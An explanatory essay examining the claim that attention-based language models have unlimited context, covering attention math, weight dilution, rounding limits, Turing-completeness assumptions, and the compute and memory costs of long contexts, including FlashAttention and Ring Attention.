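# Unlimited context in theory and the practical limits of context length in attention-based models

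## Attention, context windows and the claim that the window is unlimited

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, estimating which token should come next given the text so far. A token is usually a word or part of a word. Nearly all leading models rely on attention, an operation that lets the network draw directly on any earlier token, however far back it is. The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model or service accepts at once. For the leading commercial models at the end of 2026, it is about a million tokens.

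Explanations of attention often include the claim that the context window is, in theory, unlimited. Whether this is true matters to anyone deciding how much of an archive to give a model, all of it or only selected passages. The claim is partly right, but "unlimited" can describe several properties of a model, and a model can have one without the others.

### How attention works

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Attention already existed, but researchers had mostly added it to another kind of network. The Transformer moves information between tokens only through attention.

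The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and from that vector computes three more, called the query, the key and the value. The query describes what information would be useful at the token's place in the text. The key describes what information the token contains, in a form that can be compared with queries. The value is the information the token passes on when a query matches its key. The model learns the rules for computing these vectors during training.

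Suppose a text begins "Rain fell. It", which gives the three tokens "rain", "fell" and "it" if we ignore the full stop. The model has reached "it" and must determine what the word stands for. In this example, each token's key has two entries, the first measuring how noun-like the token is and the second how verb-like. Real keys have dozens of entries or more, and the entries rarely have a meaning that anyone can name. The query for "it" is (2, 0), so it matches nouns. The match score is the dot product of the query and a key, which is found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. For "rain", whose key is (1, 0), the score is 2×1 + 0×0 = 2.

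| Token | Key | Match score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.665 | (10, 0) |
| fell | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.090 | (0, 10) |
| it | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.245 | (2, 2) |

The softmax function turns the scores into weights. It raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 1 and 2.72, and then divides each result by their total, 11.11. The weights are always positive and sum to one. The model then multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results, which gives (7.14, 1.39). This is mostly the information from "rain", with some from the other two tokens.

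Vaswani and colleagues wrote the whole procedure in one line:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, one row per token, so QKᵀ is the full table of match scores. The only new element is the division by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a key. Dot products over many entries tend to be large. If the entries of query and key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large scores push softmax into a region where the network gets almost no signal to learn from, so they scaled the scores down. In the example, d_k is 2, the scaled scores are 1.41, 0 and 0.71, and the weights become 0.576, 0.140 and 0.284, so "rain" still has the largest weight but by a smaller margin.

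A model that writes from left to right must not draw on later tokens, so during training it sets their scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. The output is an average, so the model receives a blend of values and never an exact copy of the earlier text. Vaswani and colleagues acknowledged this drawback, which they called "reduced effective resolution". To counter it, they ran several attention operations side by side, eight in the original model, each with its own queries, keys and values, so that one could pick up a noun and another something else.

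The case for an unlimited window starts from two observations about the formula. First, it sets no maximum number of tokens. A fourth token would add one key, one score and one weight to the table above, and so would the ten-millionth. Each new token would also take a little weight from the others, since the weights still sum to one. Second, the formula does not include distance. The model gets any information about the order of tokens from a positional encoding, which the designers supply separately.

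### What attention changed

The claim is usually accompanied by a comparison with recurrent networks, the standard design for text before 2017. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and summarizes what it has read in a fixed-size vector called the hidden state, which it updates with each new token. Any information from page 1 that is still available on page 300 must have survived every update in between, in a vector that has not grown. Improved versions such as the long short-term memory network (LSTM) learn which parts of the state to keep, which helps, but the signal from a given token still tends to fade over a few hundred tokens.

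Vaswani and colleagues compared path lengths, meaning the maximum number of steps a signal needs to get from one position in a text to another. This number grows in proportion to the length of the text, n, in a recurrent network, but is constant in a full attention layer. They also listed two intermediate cases. In convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring tokens through a small sliding filter, the number of steps can grow as the logarithm of n. Attention that covers only a neighbourhood of r tokens needs about n/r steps. Ignoring constant factors, a signal between the first and last tokens of a million-token text therefore needs about a million steps in a recurrent network, 1,000 in attention restricted to neighbourhoods of 1,000 tokens, 13 in a convolutional network with a filter three tokens wide, and one in full attention.

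Short paths matter for learning as well as for reading, because a network learns by sending corrections backwards along the same routes. This is a good argument, well supported by the later success of Transformers, but it concerns only how easily a network can learn a long-range connection. The experiments in the 2017 paper covered translation and grammatical parsing, which both work sentence by sentence, so they provide no evidence about book-length texts.

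The usual comparison omits that a recurrent network has no maximum input length either. It can keep taking in tokens indefinitely, and processing the thousandth takes no more computation than processing the first, but it cannot go back to earlier tokens. So if attention has an unlimited window in some sense that recurrent networks do not, that sense must concern referring back to the text, not just accepting text of any length.

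### The claim and its better-known version

For years, tutorials have commonly said that recurrent networks have a short window to refer to, LSTMs have a somewhat longer one, and attention, in theory and given enough computing power, has an infinite one. This is a reasonable simplification for beginners, but "given enough computing power" misleadingly suggests that hardware is the only limit on context length.

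Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a similar claim in an interview with Alex Kantrowitz on the Big Technology Podcast that premiered on July 30, 2025 (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). Kantrowitz had raised the common criticism that language models stop learning once training is over. Amodei answered that models do learn within the context window, even though their weights (the numbers fixed in training) stay the same. He said that, from a machine-learning perspective, nothing prevents a context of 100 million words today, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. The obstacle, in his words, is "really inference support". Inference means running a finished model for its users, so the obstacle he had in mind is one of engineering and expense. He added that a context of this size would fill many, though not all, of the gaps left by the lack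 of continual learning.

Anthropic's *Introducing 100K Context Windows* (2023) announced a window of 100,000 tokens, or around 75,000 words. At that rate, 100 million words come to about 133 million tokens, some 130 times the window of Anthropic's strongest public model in November 2026, sixteen months after the interview.

This gap is compatible with Amodei's claim, since he said where the obstacle was, but it suggests that the obstacle is big. His opinion deserves weight because he runs a company that trains such models and sees results that outsiders do not. But he made the remark in passing, in a conversation about something else, and offered no measurement of how well a model would use a detail from the first million words of a 100-million-word context. His remark is better support for the claim that the context could be made that long than for the claim that a model would use it well.

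### Three lengths that the claim runs together

Much of the confusion goes away once three quantities have separate names.

The context window, or advertised length, is the maximum length of input a model accepts. *Transformers*, a textbook chapter from Stanford, describes it as the input vectors, x₁ to xₙ, that the network maps to the same number of outputs. In a commercial service, the provider sets this limit and rejects longer inputs.

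A model's training length is the length of the longest sequences its developers trained it on. The attention formula allows the model to run on longer texts, but whether it handles them well has to be tested. Vaswani and colleagues considered this question when they introduced the Transformer. They tried two ways of encoding position, found nearly identical results, and chose the one built from sine waves because it "may allow the model to extrapolate" to sequences longer than those in training.

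The effective context length is the longest input at which a model still performs a given task to a given standard, so it varies with both the task and the standard. To use invented figures, a model with a window of a million tokens, trained on sequences of up to 200,000, might find a person's name in a text of 800,000 tokens nineteen times out of twenty, yet fail to reconcile two contradictory clauses in a contract once the text exceeds 60,000 tokens.

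The claim of unlimited context conflates the attention formula, the context window and the effective context length. The formula sets no maximum length. The listener takes this to mean that the window has no maximum, then assumes that the model can handle whatever fits in the window, and so ends up with a belief about effective length that nobody has argued for.

### The windows on offer at the end of 2026

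The leading models advertise context windows of similar length. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, has a window of 1 million tokens, or about 1,500 A4 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. GPT-6 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, according to OpenAI's documentation, *GPT-6 Astra*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17 with the same window, according to two third-party listings, TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* and ModelIndex's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon also has a window of 1 million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (High) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*.

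The advertised context window overstates how much text a user can put in. OpenAI divides GPT-6 Astra's 1,050,000 tokens into at most 922,000 of input and 128,000 of output. Gemini 4 Argon has no fixed split, but its input, its answer and the reasoning it writes out before answering all share one window (杨, 2026, *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*, on the Chinese technology site DoNews), so a long chain of reasoning leaves less room for documents. Price is another practical limit. According to TrustList, a GPT-6.2 Astra request with more than 272,000 input tokens is charged double the normal input rate on all of them, so filling the input once costs nearly $15, excluding output.

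Anthropic counted 72,000 tokens in *The Great Gatsby*, so a window of a million tokens would hold nearly fourteen copies. GPT-3, the best-known model of 2020, had a window of only 2,048 tokens, which *Efficient Attention*, an annotated online bibliography, lists among that model's most frustrating limitations. Claude's window grew from 9,000 tokens to 100,000 in May 2023. According to an essay in The Long Context, a version of Gemini had reached 2 million by 2024, and the newest Gemini's window is now half that size.

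That history counts against the idea that the length of the context window follows from the principle of attention. GPT-3 already used attention, and the formula had no maximum then either. The advertised length has since grown by a factor of several hundred, and at Google it has also come down again. What attention allows in theory did not change during that time, so something else sets the length.

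### An order for checking the claim

When someone says that a model has unlimited context, or 10 million tokens of it, it makes sense to begin with what can be settled on paper and leave the expensive experiments for last. The questions then come in this order:

1. Principle. Can the design refer to a token at any distance, and does that token keep a useful share of the weight as the text grows?
2. Cost. How much computation and memory does the stated length require, given that the number of comparisons in full attention grows with the square of the length?
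3. Training. How long were the texts on which the developers trained the model, and does its way of encoding position carry over to longer ones?
4. What the model actually reads. Does it compare each token with every earlier one, or does it save money by skipping most of them?
5. Tests. At the stated length, does the model find what a user asks for wherever it stands in the text, and can it reason over several such pieces at once?

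## Checking the claim in principle

The claim is right about the attention formula, and it is also supported by the way a Transformer's memory grows with the text. The model keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache, so a text twice as long produces a cache twice as large. A recurrent network has only a fixed-size state, and this difference has provable consequences.

### What a fixed-size memory cannot do

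*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) examines when a model can copy a text it has just read. For models with a fixed-size state, it limits the number of such texts by a counting argument. A state of b bits can take 2^b values, while a vocabulary of k tokens allows k^L texts of length L. When the model starts to write, the state is all it has left of the text, so two texts that lead to the same state get the same copy, which is wrong for at least one of them. The model can therefore copy at most 2^b of the k^L texts correctly.

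For example, a state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each can hold about 2,000 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Storing 2,100 such tokens would take about 780 more bits than the state has, so the chance of a perfect copy is at most 1 in 2^780. More tokens of ordinary prose fit because prose is more predictable, but a state of any fixed size still has a limit.

Jelassi and colleagues also proved that a Transformer with only two layers can copy far longer texts by looking up the last few words it wrote. After writing "the river froze", for example, it finds those words in the original passage and writes the word that follows them. This fails only when the same run of words occurs twice in the passage, which is rarer for longer runs. For random text, the size of the network needs to grow only with the logarithm of the text's length.

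A proof that such a network exists does not show that training will find it, so the researchers also ran experiments. They trained Transformers, LSTMs and Mamba (a newer fixed-state design) to copy strings of up to 50 letters, then tested them on strings of up to 1,000. The fixed-state models' accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded the training length. The Transformers' accuracy declined gradually, and one with a positional encoding designed for the task copied almost perfectly at 1,000 letters. They also gave pretrained language models a phone book and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, the smallest Transformer, at 410 million parameters, beat the largest Mamba, at 2.8 billion.

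In one variant of the experiment, the question came before the text, and the fixed-state models did perfectly on longer inputs because they could discard everything that did not match the question. Attention's advantage therefore lies in answering questions that were not known when the model processed the text. Questions about an archive are usually of this kind, which is a good reason to take the claim of unlimited context seriously.

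### How the weight thins out

The KV cache keeps every token, but softmax has a fixed total weight to divide among them. Suppose that one token scores D above the n − 1 others, which all have the same score. Only differences between scores matter to softmax, so we can set the others to zero. The weight of the leading token is then

$$w=\frac{e^{D}}{e^{D}+n-1}$$

With D = 10, e^D is about 22,000. That easily outweighs a thousand other tokens, but not a million. Solving for D gives the gap that a chosen weight requires:

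$$D=\ln(n-1)+\ln\frac{w}{1-w}$$

| Tokens in the text | Weight when D = 10 | Gap needed for a weight of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 9.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 11.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 13.7 |
| 1 million | 0.02 | 16.0 |
| 133 million | 0.0002 | 20.9 |

The last row is the context of 100 million words that Amodei had in mind. This thinning out, usually called dilution, looks alarming in the second column but much less so in the third. The gap has to grow with the logarithm of n, so each tenfold increase in length adds only 2.3 to it. A model that could widen its gaps at that rate would have no problem with dilution.

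In real text the other scores are not equal. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) derives the exact law for one token's weight,

$$w=\frac{1}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

where r is the average of e^(−gap) over all the other tokens. It also reports that a curve of this form fits trained models well, in tests where the model had to fetch the token one, two or three places back (R² between 0.91 and 0.94, where 1 is a perfect fit).

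Because r is an average of exponentials, a few tokens that score close to the target can dominate it. One token scoring 1 below the target takes as much weight as 8,100 tokens scoring 10 below it. In a contract, an earlier draft of the clause being sought may therefore do more harm than hundreds of unrelated pages. In retrieval tests, *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) similarly attributes most of the loss that grows with length to conflicting statements.

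### Why a finished model falls behind

The required gap between scores grows without limit as the text gets longer, and a trained model may be unable to produce it. Suppose all scores lie between −B and B. The numerator of any weight is then at most e^B, and the denominator, which has n terms, is at least n·e^(−B). So no weight can exceed e^(2B)/n, and for any fixed B, every weight approaches zero as n grows.

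*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that this happens in every Transformer built from the usual parts. The vocabulary is finite, the operations are continuous, and attention only takes averages, so the vectors inside the network stay within a bounded region however long the text is. Bounded queries and keys have bounded dot products, so some B always exists.

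How soon this matters depends on the size of B. Veličković and colleagues fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to two of Google's open Gemma models. For each attention head, one of the attention operations that run side by side, they measured the spread between the highest and lowest scores. The average spread was 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger. With a spread of 5.7, one token can have at most about 7% of the weight among 4,000 tokens and 0.03% among a million. But the widest spread in the larger model was 32.7, which could in principle let a head give one token most of the weight in a text of 100 trillion tokens. These figures are upper limits, since the score gap between a target and a typical token is smaller than the full spread. Still, they suggest that the theorem alone does not rule out a million tokens, or even a billion, for the sharpest heads.

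The experiment in the same paper looks worse. Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with one attention head to pick out the largest of up to 16 items, then tested it on more than 16.

| Items | 16 | 128 | 1,024 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.6% | 89.7% | 53.8% | 12.4% |

Dilution would produce such a fall. A gap of 4.9 gives the largest of 16 items 90% of the weight, but the same gap among 16,384 items gives it less than 1%. However, the task probably became harder too, because the items came from the same distribution at every size, and the more numbers one draws from a range, the closer the largest two tend to be.

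A simpler task avoids this complication. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, trained Transformers to say whether a string of zeros and ones begins with a 1, which is no harder for long strings than for short ones. Networks trained on strings of 10 symbols did hardly better than guessing on strings of 1,000. Chiang and Cholak also designed a simple network for the task by hand, and it is reliable only if the gap exceeds ln(n − 1). By the formula above, the first symbol then holds more than half the weight. They attribute the trained networks' failure to training, which makes the gap large enough for the lengths in the training data but does not push it further. If they are right, the length at which a particular model falls behind depends less on the softmax formula than on the model's training data.

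### What rounding adds

A token with a tiny weight still changes the output a little, and in exact arithmetic even the smallest change is detectable. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) shows that replacing one symbol in a text of length n changes the final output of a softmax Transformer by at most a constant divided by n. This seriously limits the model on tasks like parity, which asks whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s, because changing any symbol reverses the correct answer. Hahn showed that as strings get longer, the model's predictions on such a task become no better than chance. A recurrent network can solve parity at any length by keeping one bit and flipping it at every 1.

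Chiang and Cholak answered Hahn with a Transformer whose weights they chose by hand. It decides parity correctly at every length, which they checked on strings of up to 1,000 symbols. This is consistent with Hahn's result because the probability it gives to the right answer is only just above one half and approaches one half as the string grows. They could not get an ordinary Transformer to learn parity from examples with any of the settings they tried.

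Real hardware rounds numbers, so a margin that keeps shrinking eventually disappears. Many language models run in bfloat16, a number format that keeps between two and three significant digits. Suppose attention averages n tokens with equal weights, and every token has the value 1 except one, which has the value 0. The average is 1 − 1/n. Beyond 512 tokens, bfloat16 rounds this to exactly 1, so the odd token has no effect on any later step in the network.

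Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*. They compared a text with the same text plus one more repetition of its last token. As the text grows, the vectors from which the model predicts the next token become arbitrarily similar for the two texts, provided that the positional information fades with distance. With strings of one repeated digit, a Gemma model's vectors became indistinguishable at machine precision after about 50 digits. Gemini 1.5, a leading model at the time, began to get the last digit wrong when a zero followed about 300 ones.

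A long run of identical digits is close to a worst case. The vectors collapsed later when the digits varied, and inserting a comma after every third digit kept them apart. A novel rarely contains anything like 300 identical tokens in a row, though a server log or a column of zeros in a spreadsheet might. So rounding limits a model's ability to count and to spot an exception among near-identical entries, but these results give little reason to expect it to make a model miss a distinctive sentence in varied prose.

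### Ways to keep the weight concentrated

If the gap has to grow with the logarithm of n, designers can build that growth into the formula. Chiang and Cholak did this by multiplying every score by log n before the softmax. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, added a factor s that the model learns separately for each head, so that a token with score z_i gets the weight

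$$w_i=\frac{n^{s z_i}}{\sum_j n^{s z_j}}$$

If a token's score is D higher than the scores of n − 1 equal others, its weight becomes 1/(1 + (n − 1)n^(−sD)). As the text grows, the weight approaches 1 if D is greater than 1/s and 0 if D is smaller. So the gap a token needs is now about the same at every length. This is consistent with the theorem of Veličković and colleagues, which assumes bounded scores, because multiplying by log n removes the bound.

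Suppose we choose s so that the weights at 1,000 tokens stay the same, which makes s about 0.145 and the threshold about 6.9. A token with a gap of 10 has a weight of 0.96 at 1,000 tokens, as before, but its weight rises to 0.998 at a million tokens instead of falling to 0.02. A token with a gap of 5 is below the threshold, so its weight still falls, from 0.13 to 0.02.

Nakanishi had good empirical evidence for choosing the logarithm. When he let a small model learn a separate multiplier for every length up to 1,024 tokens, the multipliers closely followed a logarithmic curve. He then tested whether models could recall a seven-digit number hidden in a long text. Models with the new formula did so fairly reliably at about ten times their training length, while the ordinary Transformer failed beyond short texts. That comparison probably overstates the formula's benefit, because he had also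 changed a setting of the positional encoding by a factor of 50 without retraining, which hurt the ordinary model even at lengths it was trained on. Chiang and Cholak found a smaller gain on a more practical task. When they trained a translation system on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested it on longer ones, scaling by log n raised its score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, from 11.4 to 12.4. Scaling made no difference when training and test sentences had the same range of lengths.

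*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) confirms that dilution occurs in larger settings and that scaling partly relieves it. The paper uses entropy, a standard measure of spread, to measure how widely a model with full attention distributes its weight. Entropy rose from 4.44 at 8,000 tokens to 7.07 at 64,000, equivalent to going from an even spread over about 85 tokens to one over about 1,180. Attention therefore became 14 times more diffuse as the text grew 8 times longer. Scaling by log length considerably reduced the resulting loss in retrieval.

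*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest test. They trained a small language model to read a collection of documents and name the one that answers a question. On one set of web-search questions, it chose correctly 95.8% of the time with 500 documents, but only 0.2% with 10,000 (about a million tokens). In the layer where the model selects its answer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. With 5,000 documents, at least one head still ranked the right document first for 33% of the questions, but the model answered only 18.8% correctly, so some of the information was present but lost in the averaging.

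Dilution cannot account for the whole fall. Gollapudi and colleagues also tested a conventional search system, which compares the question with each document separately and so has no shared weight to dilute. Its score also fell, from 95.5% to 20.2%, probably because of how they built the collections. Each question came with one right document and 24 near misses, but the smaller collections contained only a random sample of the near misses, so the larger ones were harder for any method. Dilution seems to explain only the last 20 percentage points of the language model's fall, which is the gap between it and the search system at 10,000 documents. Scaling by log n recovered most of that gap, bringing the model to about 17%, but the right document still received only about 2% of the attention in that layer.

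Rescaling cannot change which token has the highest score. Sharpening therefore helps when the right token already scores highest, but makes the error worse when another token does. A longer text gives more chances for that to happen. If the scores of irrelevant tokens follow a bell curve, the highest of a thousand is typically 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of a million 4.9. Veličković and colleagues tried a different remedy, sharpening the softmax according to how diffuse it had become, and ran into the same problem. In their test of finding the largest item, it raised accuracy at 1,024 items only from 53.8% to 57.7%.

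Another approach is to replace softmax with a function that can give a weight of exactly zero. The simplest is sparsemax, which subtracts a threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the threshold so that the remaining weights sum to one. A token whose score is at least 1 higher than all others then gets the entire weight, however many tokens there are. *DashAttention* (2026) uses entmax, a family of functions that runs from softmax to sparsemax, and proves that entmax avoids dilution under certain conditions. *Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling* (2026) lists several other functions of this kind. Training is difficult because a token with zero weight contributes nothing to the output, so the network gets no signal that the weight should have been higher. Veličković and colleagues, who favour more research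 in this direction, conceded in their 2024 paper that such alternatives had not matched the success of the ordinary Transformer at scale.

### What the Turing-completeness proof assumes

Some defences of unlimited context appeal to a theorem instead. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, a device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. A system is Turing-complete if it can imitate any such machine, and so run any algorithm. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, proved that Transformers are Turing-complete. This does not by itself mean that a Transformer can handle a text of any length.

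In the proof, the Transformer writes out a log of the machine's run. Each new output records the machine's internal state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To continue, the Transformer needs the symbol now under the machine's reading head. One attention layer computes the head's position from the past moves. Another finds the most recent step when the head was in that position and copies the symbol from that entry in the log.

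The proof requires three assumptions. The numbers inside the network have unlimited precision, so rounding never occurs. Attention is "hard", meaning that the token with the highest score gets all the weight, so dilution never occurs. The Transformer can write any number of outputs before it gives its answer. Because the log serves as the tape and the model has to find any entry in it without error, the proof assumes a perfectly usable context of unlimited length, so it cannot be evidence that such a context exists.

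The theorem also doesn't set attention apart from older designs. Pérez and colleagues pointed out that recurrent networks had been known to be Turing-complete since the 1990s. In that proof, the network packs a whole string into the digits of a single number. The string 100110 becomes 0.311331 in base 4, with a 3 for each one and a 1 for each zero. With unlimited precision, a fixed-size state can store a string of any length this way, so the limit on copying disappears. The assumption about precision therefore removes the advantage that attention has over a recurrent network in practice. *Big Bird* (2020) extends the theorem to attention that skips most earlier tokens, which again shows that Turing-completeness is a poor guide to what a model can look up directly.

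Pérez and colleagues noted that their Transformer is no longer Turing-complete with fixed precision. However, *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026), which describes software that turns any Turing machine into the weights of a network, cites a 2025 paper entitled *Constant bit-size transformers are Turing complete*. Precision may therefore be less of an obstacle to universal computation than it seemed in 2019. But the software calculates the weights directly and it too relies on hard attention, whereas commercial language models get their weights from training on text and use softmax or something close to it.

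### The form in which the claim is true

The claim holds for a Transformer with dense attention whose positional encoding is defined at every position. Such a model has no maximum input length. With exact arithmetic, each layer attends directly to every earlier token with a weight above zero in a text of any finite length. This requires a store of keys and values that grows in proportion to the length of the text. A model with a fixed-size state and finite precision cannot provide the same access to every earlier token at every text length.

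"Unlimited" here means that there is no fixed maximum, in the way that there is no largest whole number. It does not mean that the context is ever infinite, and it does not guarantee that a token has a useful share of the weight. For a token to keep at least a share w, the average of e^(−gap) over the other tokens must be no more than

$$\frac{1-w}{w\,(n-1)}$$

With ordinary softmax and w above zero, a trained model can meet this condition only up to some finite length, which depends largely on its training. If the designers scale the scores by log n, or replace softmax with a function such as sparsemax, a constant lead in score over every other token is enough at any length. The model still has to give the right token that lead, and a longer text contains more tokens that might score close to it or higher.

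## Counting the compute and memory that a long context needs

Amodei said that the obstacle to a context of 100 million words was inference support. If a model's design is public, three short formulas give a good estimate of the size of that obstacle. Two give the computation needed for prefill, the processing of the whole input before the first output token. The third gives the size of the KV cache that prefill leaves in memory.

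### The formulas

Each of a model's parameters (the weights fixed in training) takes part in about one multiplication and one addition for every token, so a model with N parameters reading n tokens performs roughly

$$2Nn$$

operations on its parameters. This part of the work grows in proportion to the length of the text.

Attention adds work for every pair of tokens. Let d be the attention width, meaning the number of entries in a token's query when the queries of all heads in a layer are laid end to end. Matching a query with one key takes d multiplications and d additions. Adding the corresponding value to the output takes as many again, so each pair costs 4d operations. No token attends to later ones, which leaves about n²/2 pairs. In a model with L layers, attention therefore takes

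$$4d\times\frac{n^2}{2}\times L=2Ldn^2$$

operations. Dividing this by 2Nn gives the ratio of attention work to parameter work, nLd/N. The two are equal when n = N/(Ld). Well below that length, doubling the text roughly doubles the work, and well above it, doubling the text roughly quadruples it. Some models send each token through only part of the network. N then counts only that part, so attention overtakes the parameters at a shorter length.

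The KV cache holds one key and one value per token, for each layer and each key-value head:

$$\text{bytes}=2\times L\times\text{key-value heads}\times\text{head size}\times\text{bytes per number}\times n$$

### A worked example

The developers of today's leading models do not publish these dimensions, but Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 dense-attention model with 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 126 layers, a width of 16,384, 128 query heads and 8 key-value heads. *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) gives the head size as 128. At 16 bits per number, each token takes up 2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes of cache, or about half a megabyte. Attention takes as much compute as the parameters do at a context length of 405 billion ÷ (126 × 16,384), or about 196,000 tokens.

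| Tokens | Parameter work (10¹⁵ operations) | Attention work (10¹⁵ operations) | Attention ÷ parameters | KV cache at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.1 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 5.2 GB |
| 128,000 | 104 | 68 | 0.65 | 66 GB |
| 196,000 | 159 | 159 | 1.0 | 101 GB |
| 1 million | 810 | 4,130 | 5.1 | 516 GB |
| 10 million | 8,100 | 413,000 | 51 | 5.2 TB |
| 133 million | 108,000 | 73 million | 678 | 69 TB |

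Attention accounts for a small share of the network's computation on a prompt of 10,000 tokens, but at a million tokens it takes five times as much computation as everything else in the network.

In *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference*, Yang, Yang and colleagues at Meta (2024) ran this model on a million tokens using 128 Nvidia H100 GPUs, the chips on which most such models ran at the time. Prefill took 77 seconds. Using the same two formulas, they counted 4.9 × 10¹⁸ operations, which means that each GPU performed about 502 trillion operations per second. This was 63% of its theoretical maximum and left little room to improve efficiency. Llama 3.1 405B supports a window of only 128,000 tokens, however, and the run tested its speed on a million tokens, not whether it could make good use of them.

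The formulas also predict how the time grows. On one machine with eight GPUs, Yang and colleagues measured 1.74 seconds for 8,000 tokens and 42 seconds for 128,000, a 24-fold increase. The formulas give a 25-fold increase in operations.

At the speed of the million-token run, the same 128 GPUs would need thirteen days to process the 133 million tokens in the last row before the model wrote its first word. This estimate is for an older model on older chips, and a company with newer ones would need less time, but it gives an idea of how much computation "inference support" has to cover.

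A long prompt can slow a model mainly because it has more tokens to process, rather than because attention's work grows with the square of n. In *Context Discipline and Performance Correlation*, Ponnusamy, Chandran and Hossain (2026) put up to 15,000 words of irrelevant text in front of general knowledge questions. Llama 3.1 70B took about 720% longer to answer than when it got the bare question, while its accuracy fell only from 98.5% to 98%. They attributed the slowdown to the pairwise comparisons and to the traffic between the GPU's memories. But this model has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, so the attention work equals the parameter work only at about 107,000 tokens. At 15,000 words, or around 20,000 tokens, attention adds less than a fifth to the parameter work. Most of the delay probably came from processing 20,000 more tokens. The 720% figure is rough because it averages five of the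 200 questions.

### FlashAttention

For years, memory was a tighter limit on context length than the number of operations. A GPU has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster one on the chip. The standard way to compute attention writes the full table of match scores to main memory, reads it back to apply softmax, writes the resulting weights, and reads those to average the values. For a million tokens, the table for a single head has 10¹² entries and takes 2 TB, while the largest GPUs of 2022 had 80 GB of memory.

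*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) gets the same result without storing the table. The program loads a block of keys and values into the fast memory, scores a block of queries against it, and discards the scores after using them. Softmax divides by a total over all tokens, which the program can't compute until it reaches the last block. So for each query it keeps the highest score so far, a running total of the exponentials and a running average of the values, and corrects them with each new block.

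The three-token example from earlier shows how this works. The scores were 2 for "rain", 0 for "fell" and 1 for "it", and the values were (10, 0), (0, 10) and (2, 2). The calculation is slightly simpler if we keep a weighted sum of the values and divide only at the end. Suppose "fell" and "it" are processed first.

1. The highest score so far is 1. Measured from there, the exponentials are e⁻¹ = 0.368 for "fell" and e⁰ = 1 for "it", which total 1.368. The weighted sum of the values is (2, 5.68).
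2. "Rain" then comes in with a score of 2, the new maximum. Multiplying the old totals by e⁻¹ puts them on the new scale, which gives 0.503 and (0.736, 2.09).
3. "Rain" itself adds 1 to the total and (10, 0) to the sum, which makes 1.503 and (10.736, 2.09).
4. Dividing the sum by the total gives (7.14, 1.39), exactly as before.

Nothing in this procedure is an approximation, and the order of the blocks makes no difference to the result.

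The savings are in data movement and peak memory. On a GPT-2 model reading 1,024 tokens, Dao and colleagues cut the data moved to and from main memory in each training step of the attention computation from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB, and cut the time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. The extra memory grows in proportion to n instead of n².

In that test, the number of operations rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion, because the program recalculates the discarded scores when training needs them again. Dao and colleagues state that the running time still grows with the square of the length. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, notes that memory traffic does too, although with a much smaller constant. Dao and colleagues also proved that no exact method can improve on this growth in traffic for every size of fast memory. FlashAttention made contexts of hundreds of thousands of tokens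 possible on real hardware, but it still performs the 2Ldn² operations.

### Ring Attention

Even without the table, one device soon runs out of memory, because each layer needs the previous layer's output for every token. Liu, Zaharia and Abbeel (2023), in *Ring Attention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context*, calculated that 100 million tokens would take more than 1,000 GB even for a modest model with a width of 1,024. They solved this by splitting the text across many devices.

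Each device computes the queries, keys and values for one stretch of the text. It first matches its queries with its own keys, while sending those keys and values to the next device in a ring and receiving another set from the device behind it. It then matches the same queries with the new set, adds the result to its running totals as in FlashAttention, and passes the set on. Once the sets have gone all the way round, each device has matched its queries with every key. The transfers add no time as long as computing with one set takes longer than sending it. For Nvidia's A100 GPUs, this requires about 6,000 tokens per device with fast connections and 150,000 with slower ones.

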